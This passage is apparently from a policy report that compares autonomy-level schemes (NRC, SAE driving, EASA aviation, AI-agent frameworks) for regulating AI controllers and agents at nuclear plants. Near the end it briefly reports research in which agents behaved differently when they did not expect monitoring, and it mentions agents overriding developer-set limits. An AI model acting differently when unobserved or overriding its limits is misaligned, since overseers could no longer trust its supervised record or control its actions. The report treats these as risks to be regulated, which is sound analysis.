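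People supervising test cars can also stop paying attention. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber was developing cars to run without drivers, so SAE's current approach to test vehicles would put the feature at Level 4. But the car's safety that night depended on a supervisor, and the NRC's scale would have reflected that.

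SAE Level 3 has a much shorter record. In 2021, Honda offered 100 cars with such a feature for lease in Japan. That December, German regulators approved a Mercedes feature for heavy highway traffic at up to 60 kilometers per hour (37 miles per hour). So few cars in such narrow domains can't provide much evidence about rare crashes. The consumer guide *The 6 Levels of Autonomous Driving Explained (2026 Edition)* (safe-self-drive.pages.dev, 2026) described SAE Level 3 as stalling for consumers while driverless SAE Level 4 taxis spread.

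One likely reason is that SAE Level 3 requires the developer to build a system that can drive without supervision, but still doesn't let the owner sleep. The car also has to predict trouble early enough for someone who may be watching a film to take over. For the same reasons, a reactor developer might go straight from constant supervision to a controller that can always start a safe shutdown by itself.

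Driverless taxis have provided far more data. In February 2026 Waymo, the largest US operator, said it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. An earlier study by its own researchers covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver and found about 85 percent fewer crashes causing a suspected serious injury or death than expected of human drivers in the same areas. This is good evidence that a system without a supervisor can be safer than an ordinary driver, at least where Waymo operates. The result may not hold in London's medieval street layout, which The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes as a maze of cars, buses, bikers and jaywalkers.

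The study covers too few miles to show much about deaths. US roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would involve about 0.7 deaths. Even with no deaths, a company would need about 250 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below the US average.

The problem is much worse for reactors. By the same arithmetic, an owner would need about 300,000 reactor-years without core damage to show from experience alone that it happens less than once in 100,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 1,000 identical reactors would need 300 years to accumulate that much experience. Owners could learn from more common events, such as unplanned shutdowns, but the NRC would still have to rely mostly on analysis and testing for the worst accidents.

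Driverless cars have also shown that fallback can go wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a sensible way to reduce risk, but the taxi had misclassified the crash. Similarly, a reactor controller could respond to a suspected leak by closing a valve that the reactor needs for cooling. Reviewers would need to test the fallback on wrong diagnoses as well as correct ones.

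### What the NRC could borrow

The most useful idea is to state the operating domain and fallback alongside the level, which would tell a reviewer much more than the level alone. SAE already pairs a level with a domain in what it calls a "usage specification". An NRC version for a trained reactor controller might read: "NRC Level 3, for power between 30 and 100 percent. A remote operator takes over within ten minutes of an alarm. If nobody responds, separate equipment shuts down the reactor."

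The NRC could also divide NRC Level 3 where SAE separates its Levels 2 and 3. An applicant relying on constant supervision would need evidence that operators stay attentive. If operators instead take over only when alerted, the applicant would need evidence that the system alerts them in time and that they can understand the plant's condition quickly enough to help. If an operator only gives occasional advice, and the reactor can shut down safely without that advice, the applicant might need less evidence about the operator and more about the automatic fallback.

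Assigning levels to features would also suit tools that do several jobs, like Utility G's screening software, which was at more than one NRC level on the same day.

The British approach is a better model for verification than SAE's. The NRC can't rely on a developer's design intent to determine whether a controller needs an operator, or assume that operators will follow the manual. It could ask the developer to propose an operating domain and a role for the operator, then check whether the system is safe under those conditions.

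The analogy is weakest on consequence, or how much harm a system could do. SAE can leave this out because its scale imposes no requirements and because a car can do less harm than a reactor accident. The NRC would still have to rate consequence separately, even for controllers with the same kind of domain and fallback.

Control rooms also have crews, while SAE usually assumes one driver. Three operators might share the job of watching an algorithm, and each might assume another is doing it. An applicant would have to specify who watches which display and who has the authority to take over.

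## European aviation levels with requirements attached

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules. Unlike SAE International and the NRC, it uses its AI levels to help select what a developer has to show. The second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (March 2024), contains about 130 numbered objectives. The objectives that apply to a system depend on its AI level and on how serious a failure would be.

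### What the AI does and what the human can overrule

EASA has three main levels, each split into A and B. The table below paraphrases them. The matches with the NRC's levels are an interpretation, and the example at EASA Level 3B is invented.

| EASA level | What the AI does | Authority the human keeps | Example | Closest NRC level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyzes information | Full | A display shows a pilot where the runway is | 1 or 2 |
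| 1B | Helps the human choose an action | Full | Software suggests a radio frequency | 2 |
| 2A | Acts, and may decide, while the human can check every decision | Full | Software sets up the aircraft for landing | 2 or 3 |
| 2B | Makes some decisions independently and shares tasks with the human | Partial | A virtual copilot | 3 |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human who can override it when safety requires | Limited, after an alert | One person supervises a fleet of drones | 3 |
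| 3B | Decides and acts with no human involved | None | A drone flies with nobody monitoring it | 4 |

An AI system moves from EASA Level 1A to 1B when it helps with a choice. A display at 1A might show that an aircraft is too high on its approach. If it also proposed abandoning the landing, it would be at 1B. FOR-DEC AI is software that helps flight crews compare options. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) lists it among the finalists in an EASA competition and quotes its developer as saying that the pilot remains the decision-maker. The software still seems to be at 1B, because comparing options is part of deciding.

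Both kinds of advice would fall under NRC Level 2 if they could affect safety, but the human-factors experiments tentatively support separating them, much as EASA does.

At EASA Levels 2A and 2B, the system can act by itself, and the human can intervene in every action. The designers of a 2A system fix the division of tasks beforehand, and the human can check each decision. At 2B, the system makes some decisions without approval, and the human and the system can redistribute tasks during the work. In EASA's example of a jointly managed descent, the AI system handles the speed and the pilot handles the aircraft's attitude and trim, so each needs information about what the other is doing.

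At EASA Level 3A, a person is still available, perhaps remotely, but steps in only when alerted. At Level 3B, no one is available. EASA puts constant supervision and takeover after an alert at different levels, while NRC Level 3 combines them.

### How an applicant finds the level

EASA wants applicants to describe how people will use a system before they classify it. The main steps are:

1. Identify the users, their responsibilities and the expertise they need.
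2. List the goals and main tasks for which they will use the system.
3. Define what the system includes, who does which task, and the operating domain.
4. Break the system into functions and find the ones that use machine learning.
5. Choose a level and justify it.

Applicants should classify the main tasks rather than every small function. Otherwise, an image filter that adjusts brightness without asking the pilot could put a simple display at a high level. If a system fits more than one level, the highest applies and stays the same throughout the system's use. Utility G's screening tool would therefore have one EASA level.

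The boundary rules don't settle every case, such as the valve software that acts after an operator presses "approve". EASA includes systems that carry out a human's decision in Level 2A, but a note in the same paper also allows automatic action at Level 1. Applicants who are in doubt have to assume the higher level, so the valve software would be at 2A, and its applicant couldn't use the ambiguity to claim Level 1.

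### How level and criticality select the objectives

The applicant also carries out a safety assessment, which assigns each part of the system an assurance level. For aircraft equipment, these levels run from A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D. Each of EASA's objectives applies from a minimum AI level upward. If an objective applies, the assurance level determines whether meeting it is optional, required, or required with an independent check.

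Applicants at every AI level have to analyze safety, information security and ethics, although some individual objectives apply only at higher levels. For example, slides by EASA's David Waller (in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*) mark some ethics objectives as starting at Level 1 and others at Level 2.

Learning assurance is the largest group of technical objectives. Engineers normally trace each requirement for aircraft software to the code that meets it. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains why this fails for a neural network, whose behavior comes from training data and numerical weights that no requirement specifies. EASA therefore wants evidence about the data, the training and the finished model, including how well the model performs in conditions that its training data didn't cover. The paper overstates how unpredictable such networks are, since a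 frozen network normally gives the same output for the same input.

One objective is to provide a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the model could do in use than in testing. EASA leaves room for different methods. A simple bound from statistics is

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/*δ*) / 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of independent test cases and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 test images and a *δ* of 5 percent, the second term is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 1.5 million images. The bound also assumes that the test images resemble what the model will encounter, which is why EASA puts so much emphasis on the operating domain.

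Developers and accident investigators need explainability to learn how a model reached its results, while a pilot needs a clear, timely explanation that helps in judging whether the proposed action is right. The human-factors objectives include preventing and detecting users' errors. Some objectives apply only at EASA Level 2B, such as letting the system and the user renegotiate their tasks, because the division of tasks at Level 2A is fixed.

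The monitoring objectives still apply after approval. The system should detect inputs outside its operating domain and outputs whose confidence is too low. The applicant has to record data for investigators and set thresholds for checking whether the assumptions behind the design still hold. If these measures leave too much uncertainty about the model, the applicant has to add another layer of protection.

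Criticality can also rule out a system. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, which uses labeled examples, only in parts at assurance level C or D, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabeled examples, only at D. EASA says the AI level is "rather independent" of criticality, so a display at EASA Level 1A could be unacceptable because pilots rely on it for something critical, while a system at 2A that performs a minor task could be accepted.

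### A camera that finds the runway

One of EASA's published use cases is Daedalean's landing aid for small aircraft. A camera on the nose photographs the ground, and a neural network finds the runway. The software calculates the aircraft's position and shows the pilot how far it is from the correct path. The operating domain is limited to hard-surface runways in daylight and good visibility.

The concept paper puts the system at EASA Level 1A because it gives the pilot information without suggesting an action. That is reasonable for the main display, but one of the system's listed functions is to signal when the pilot should abort a landing. Helping the pilot choose between landing and going around suggests Level 1B. Level 1A could still be defended because the design gives this function to the main processing unit, not the neural network, and the classification leaves out tasks that don't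 use machine learning.

The next step is the safety assessment. The system could contribute to failures rated as high as "hazardous", one category below catastrophic. On a large airliner, a failure of that severity usually requires assurance level B, which EASA doesn't yet accept for machine learning. The rules for small aircraft can allow level C, so the same AI could be acceptable in a small aircraft but not in a large airliner.

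The developers' work then shows what some of the objectives mean in practice:

- **Operating domain.** They identified six main parameters (altitude, glide slope, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather) and two for the camera, brightness and contrast.
- **Labels.** People marked the four corners of the runway in each image, and the developers checked the labels by hand and with statistics.
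- **Independent testing.** They separated training and test data by runway and landing. Two frames from the same landing can be almost identical, so putting one in each set would make the model look better than it is.
- **Performance.** They could measure how often the model finds a runway that is there, how often it reports one that isn't, and how closely its outline fits.
- **Monitoring.** The system gives an uncertainty and a validity flag with each output. Engineers can also compare its positions with satellite and radio guidance and record the disagreements.

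The suggested measure of fit is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the area where two outlines overlap divided by the total area they cover. If the model draws a box of the right size around a runway 100 pixels wide but places it 10 pixels to one side, the distance is 1 − 90/110, or about 0.18. The same 10-pixel error on a distant runway 20 pixels wide gives a distance of about 0.67. Because the pilot sees a position, the developers would need to know how such errors affect the guidance.

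The example isn't a complete approval case, because the reports behind it don't include a full set of system requirements, which the concept paper says would be central to a real assessment. The example also covers only a display. Connecting the system to an autopilot would probably raise it to EASA Level 2 or higher and could make its failures more severe, so both ratings could change.

### The same steps for a pump adviser

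A nuclear plant could use EASA's levels to classify the model described earlier, which detects odd vibration in a cooling-water pump and recommends switching to the spare. This is only an exercise, because EASA has no authority over nuclear plants and its assurance levels come from aviation.

The users are a shift supervisor, who accepts or rejects the advice, and an operator, who switches the pumps. Their main task is to keep the water flowing when a pump deteriorates. The operating domain might require the pump to run at normal speed with at least three of its four vibration sensors working. Reading the sensors and detecting the fault are EASA Level 1A functions, but recommending the spare pump is a Level 1B function, so the system is Level 1B.

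The model's criticality depends on what the pump does. If the pump cools oil for the turbine, the owner might lose a day's output because of bad advice. If the pump helps to remove decay heat, bad advice could disable equipment that the plant needs in an accident. If the safety assessment treats the first case like assurance level D and the second like level B, EASA's approach would allow the first and, for now, exclude the second, even if the model and the supervisor's role were identical.

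For the first pump, the owner would need vibration data from healthy pumps and from failing ones, which may be scarce if plants replace pumps early. The test data should come from pumps the model wasn't trained on, for the same reason that Daedalean separated runways. The supervisor would need to see which readings led to the recommendation and be warned when the model is outside its operating domain. The owner would also need to consider whether supervisors might rely too much on the model or lose the skill of diagnosing pumps themselves.

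At the NRC, the model would be at Level 2 in both cases if it could affect plant safety. Table 1 would leave these questions undecided:

| Question about the pump adviser | Answer under EASA's approach |
|---|---|
| Does recommending a pump differ from diagnosing a fault? | Yes, they are 1B and 1A |
| What if the software switches the pumps after the supervisor approves? | 2A, because doubtful cases go to the higher level |
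| What if staff use it in several ways? | The highest level counts |
| How much harm could a failure do? | The safety assessment gives a separate rating |
| Under what conditions may the plant use it? | The applicant defines an operating domain |
| What evidence does the owner need? | The objectives that the two ratings select |
| Is any use too critical for now? | Yes, at assurance levels A and B |

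A regulator could copy the questions fairly easily, but the last three answers depend on detailed aviation practice. The NRC would have to work out which nuclear failures correspond to each assurance level before it could select objectives this way.

Tools that only support analysis are harder to assign to a level. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a language model that suggests possible hazards from incident reports. Its developers put it at EASA Level 1A because an expert reviews every output before using it. The review can remove bad suggestions, but it won't reveal hazards the model missed. A nuclear plant that used a similar tool to prepare its safety analysis would have the same problem.

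In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests a different test for tools that companies use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on an output without that check, the company should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. Westinghouse wanted similar treatment from the NRC for AI used only in design.

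### What is binding and what is still a proposal

None of the 130 objectives is a general legal requirement. Aircraft makers must follow existing certification rules, which don't use the AI levels. The concept paper is early guidance, although EASA can apply parts of it to an individual project through special conditions. The EU's AI Act, which amends the main EU aviation law, has been in force since August 2024, and its obligations start in phases.

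EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. They cover EASA Levels 1 and 2, which are systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. The comment period closed in March 2026. Ryan reported that in September EASA's rulemaking system still showed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

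Industry groups are writing a technical standard, ED-324, to support this work. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists it as a draft in October, with a target publication date of December 31, 2026.

EASA's 2024 guidance defines Levels 3A and 3B but sets no objectives for them. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that keep learning after approval. It would therefore not cover a reactor controller trained by reinforcement learning with an operator who responds only to alarms, both because of the training method and because that degree of oversight falls under Level 3. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the guidance that explores Level 3 and reinforcement learning, with comments due by August 12.

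EASA has also added a Level 0, for AI that gathers or analyzes information without direct contact with a user or any link to a decision. NRC Level 0 means no AI, so the two scales now differ at this level too.

### Objections and EASA's answers so far

EASA hasn't answered the comments on its proposed rules, so its own papers are the closest thing to a reply. One objection is that some of the evidence may be impractical to collect. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls proof of complete coverage of the operating domain a "significant engineering hurdle". EASA suggests dividing the domain into small cells and checking the data in each. If Daedalean divided each of its eight parameters into five ranges, it would have 5⁸, or 390,625, cells. At ten images per cell, it would need about 3.9 million images.

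The true number may be lower because some combinations can't occur, and EASA lets applicants account for links between parameters. EASA also concedes that current technology may not meet some objectives. That is reasonable for guidance meant to prepare for later approvals, but an applicant who wants approval now still has to find the images.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* objects that neither the proposed rules nor ED-324 includes a test for whether the document governing an AI system is complete. An applicant could meet every requirement and still miss a hazard nobody thought to include. EASA's extra layer of protection partly addresses this because it can limit the harm from some unexpected errors. But the applicant uses the evidence already collected to decide whether that layer is necessary. It's also hard to see how any regulator could prove that a list of requirements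 is complete.

Attaching duties to levels may also affect what companies build. An expert quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* advised flight-training organizations to focus on Level 1 systems until rules allow higher levels. They would then gain experience with simpler tools first, as EASA expects the industry to do. But attaching duties to levels also gives developers a reason to call a recommendation "information" to get a lower level. Requiring a justification and assigning doubtful cases to the higher level should make that harder.

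A user may also have full authority but be unable to exercise it in practice. The pump adviser is at EASA Level 1B whether the supervisor has an hour or ten seconds to check its advice. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" isn't enough, and it has objectives on the timing of explanations and on over-reliance. An applicant could redesign a system to meet those objectives if its advice arrives too late to check, but the system's level would stay the same.

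## Autonomy levels proposed for AI agents

The pump adviser does one job, so its owner can list its users, tasks and operating domain before choosing an autonomy level. That is much harder with a general-purpose AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to plan a task and then carries out the steps with other software, such as a web browser or a database. The same agent might be used both to summarize a report and to reschedule a plant's maintenance.

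The NRC staff drafted Table 1 in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The table suits systems with a fixed purpose, because a system's level depends partly on whether it could affect plant safety. For a general-purpose agent, that can change with each new request. A person may also check the agent's final output without seeing the many steps that led to it.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work from a broad request, use software tools at least three times by itself and be able to change things on a computer. Agents can cause harm directly, whereas harm from chatbots often comes from people acting on their answers. Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself, so a plant that bought an agent from the index would often have little evidence to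 show a regulator.

An agent's good results on one task are weak evidence of how well it will do on another. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), agents may match or beat people at some tasks and fail dramatically at others. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose giving an agent four ratings instead of one: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much it can change its surroundings), goal complexity, and generality.

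Agents may come to support operators in control rooms. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes an agent that would help operators with procedures but would not control the reactor. It warns that most agents are designed to complete tasks rather than contain risks.

### Levels named after the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without the user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role, and illustrate the levels with a single request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

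| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a page on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both work from a shared plan, and the user can edit or take over the agent's part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice, and the user can request changes but can't take over |
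| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only for things like a password or a sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

The model, tools and computer are the same in all five rows. The rows differ only in the developer's choices about when the agent stops to involve the user and what the user can do at that point.

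Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has dozens of tools but asks before using any of them has low autonomy and high agency. For a nuclear plant, agency may matter more, because it limits how much harm the agent can do directly.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these. This condition is sensible because connecting an agent that only gives advice to one more database can allow it to alter plant records.

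The test they suggest is less convincing. An evaluator would run the agent without help, then add more help until it passed, and the least help it needed would determine its level. But this partly measures capability, which they want to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose an agent built never to ask for help fails a hard task. The test would tend to give it a lower level, even though it would still run unsupervised in a plant.

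*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts all five levels for agents that organizations build themselves. It calls for more rigorous controls at higher levels, whereas the NRC staff said in 2023 only that higher levels may require them.

### What a model can do and what it may do

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) had already separated capability from autonomy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The paper rates capability by comparing a system with skilled adults. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A separate rating covers whether the system reaches that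 level on a narrow or wide range of tasks.

Their autonomy scale has six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. These names describe the AI's role, while Feng and colleagues name their levels after the user's role, so terms that appear in both scales can be confusing. "Consultant", for example, means an AI that acts only when called on in this scale, but a person whom the agent asks for advice in Feng and colleagues' scale.

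Morris and colleagues argue that capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level people choose. A superhuman chess program can still serve as a training partner, which they class as collaboration. Even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a driving instructor may want a car with no automation.

Capability still affects risk. A better model makes fewer mistakes on a given task, though a very capable one might pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The NRC's Table 1 doesn't include capability either, so a plant could replace a poor model with an excellent one and stay at the same NRC level. In both agent schemes, people choose the level when they design or deploy the system, and one model can be at several levels at once. Table 1 could work this way too, since it describes uses of AI, but the NRC staff didn't explain how to classify a system with many uses.

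### One agent, three sets of permissions

In this invented example, a plant uses an agent to schedule about 300 maintenance jobs a week. Some of the jobs are on two backup cooling pumps, at least one of which must always be available. A bad schedule could take both pumps out of service at once or postpone an important repair, so the agent could affect plant safety.

At first, the agent drafts the schedule with a planner, who edits it and sends it to a manager for approval. After six months, the plant lets the agent prepare the schedule alone and submit it to the manager, who still decides whether to issue it. A year later, the agent issues the schedule itself, and the planner only watches the agent's log and can switch the agent off.

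| | Draft | Submit | Issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | Read work orders and staff rotas, and edit a draft | The same, plus put a schedule in the manager's approval queue | The same, plus send a schedule to the maintenance crews |
| Who checks the whole schedule first | The planner and the manager | The manager | Nobody |
| User's role | Collaborator (level 2) | Approver (level 4) | Observer (level 5) |
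| NRC level | NRC Level 2 | NRC Level 2 | NRC Level 3 |

The model is the same throughout, and each step adds a single permission. When the agent starts submitting schedules, it moves up two agent levels but stays at NRC Level 2, because a human still reviews its recommendation and decides whether to carry it out. But the plant loses one of its two human checks. If the manager spends half an hour on 300 jobs, each job gets an average of six seconds. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and start rubber-stamping.

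NRC Level 3 fits the last step only approximately, because the agent issues instructions but doesn't operate equipment. One could argue for NRC Level 2, since a technician or control-room operator might refuse to take the second pump out of service. But these workers see the jobs one at a time and probably wouldn't notice a repair that the agent left out. If the planner stopped watching the log, the agent would be closest to NRC Level 4, but its agent level would stay at 5 because its design hadn't changed.

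The same agent might also schedule the painting of the plant's offices. This can't affect safety, so it would be at NRC Level 1 with any of the three sets of permissions, though the user's role would still range from collaborator to observer. An owner who reported a single NRC level for the agent would therefore be wrong about some of its work. Listing the permissions for each type of job would be more useful.

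### Measuring autonomy from code and from use

Written permissions can differ from what the software allows. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) assessed autonomy by inspecting the code that connects an agent's model to its tools. They examined ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three researchers scored each application low, middle or high on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how it involves humans, and how well people can monitor it.

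Eight of the ten got the highest score for actions, meaning that they could run arbitrary code. Seven got the highest score for human involvement, meaning that their agents never consult the user. (At least one of these seven also had a separate agent that did ask for human input.)

The researchers measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

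Kappa, which measures agreement between the researchers, was 0.64 overall, which is fairly good, but only 0.30 for actions. The low figure may exaggerate their disagreement. With eight applications in one category and two in another, people scoring at random in those proportions would agree 68 percent of the time, so a kappa of 0.30 would mean that the researchers agreed about 78 percent of the time.

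Reading code lets a reviewer find risky permissions before anyone runs the agent. In the scheduling example, the reviewer could tell from the code whether the agent can reach the crews without going through the manager, but not whether the manager reads the schedules.

For that, somebody has to observe the agent in use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.)

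Anthropic thinks this shows that experienced users move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of careful supervision. In a sample of 500,000, only 32 percent were to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and 17 percent were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where the agent needs more help.

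The results complicate the idea that the developer chooses the level. One product with the same default settings ran with very different amounts of supervision depending on the user. A regulator who approved the scheduling agent at the approver level would want evidence from later use, such as how long managers spend on each schedule and how often they change one.

Anthropic also had Claude rate 998,481 individual uses of tools for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks of whether computer systems were working averaged 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. These results support rating consequence separately from autonomy, as the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts did in 2024. About 0.8 percent of the actions, or around 8,000, appeared irreversible.

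These ratings are rough. Claude judged each action without seeing the whole job, couldn't always tell a real action from a test, and tended to overestimate human involvement. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. Programmers can often run code to see if it works, but plant staff can't easily test whether postponing a repair was safe.

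### Should anyone build the highest level?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, oppose developing fully autonomous agents because they think risks to people grow as users give up control. A small error can spread through later steps, and actions that are safe individually can combine to cause harm. An agent that writes and runs its own code can also do things its developers didn't foresee, perhaps including overriding the limits they set. Mitchell and colleagues see many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit that requires it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy.

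They cite a 1980 false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example strongly supports human checks on decisions that could kill millions of people, but it is a weaker argument against an agent that schedules painting.

Their definition of full autonomy also differs from the others because it depends on whether a system can create and run new code "beyond predefined constraints", not on whether anyone supervises it. The agent that issues maintenance schedules without anyone's approval might never write code, so their objection to full autonomy might not cover it. A coding agent whose user approves every command could still be at the highest of their five levels, depending on what counts as a constraint.

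The main reply is that limits on use are enough. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of observer-level agents may usually outweigh the benefits, but they allow exceptions, such as a closed environment where mistakes can't affect the outside world. A plant could let the agent issue schedules in a copy of its work system for a year and compare them with the real schedules. Limits also don't have to make an agent less useful. In a small test in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), a restricted agent completed 23 of 25 tasks, while an unrestricted one completed 17 and made two unsafe changes.

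Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells agents, so it has a financial interest in the question, but its argument fits what Feng and colleagues say about rubber-stamping.

The reply is strongest when something outside the agent enforces the limit. If the plant's work system rejects any schedule that takes both pumps out of service, it blocks that mistake regardless of how the agent reasons. Limits that rely on the agent following instructions are weaker. *Regulating AI Agents* cites research in which agents appeared to follow instructions when they expected monitoring but behaved differently otherwise. A year of good schedules under a manager's review is therefore incomplete evidence of how the agent will perform without that review.

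Permissions can also be temporary. *Soei* (2026) proposes that a coding agent earn a level for one class of task by meeting set evidence requirements, and automatically lose it if its performance falls, for example after a model upgrade. A plant could let its agent issue painting schedules on this basis but still require the manager's approval for pump work. Extending the arrangement to the pumps would be harder, because omitting an inspection from the schedule might not cause a visible failure for years.
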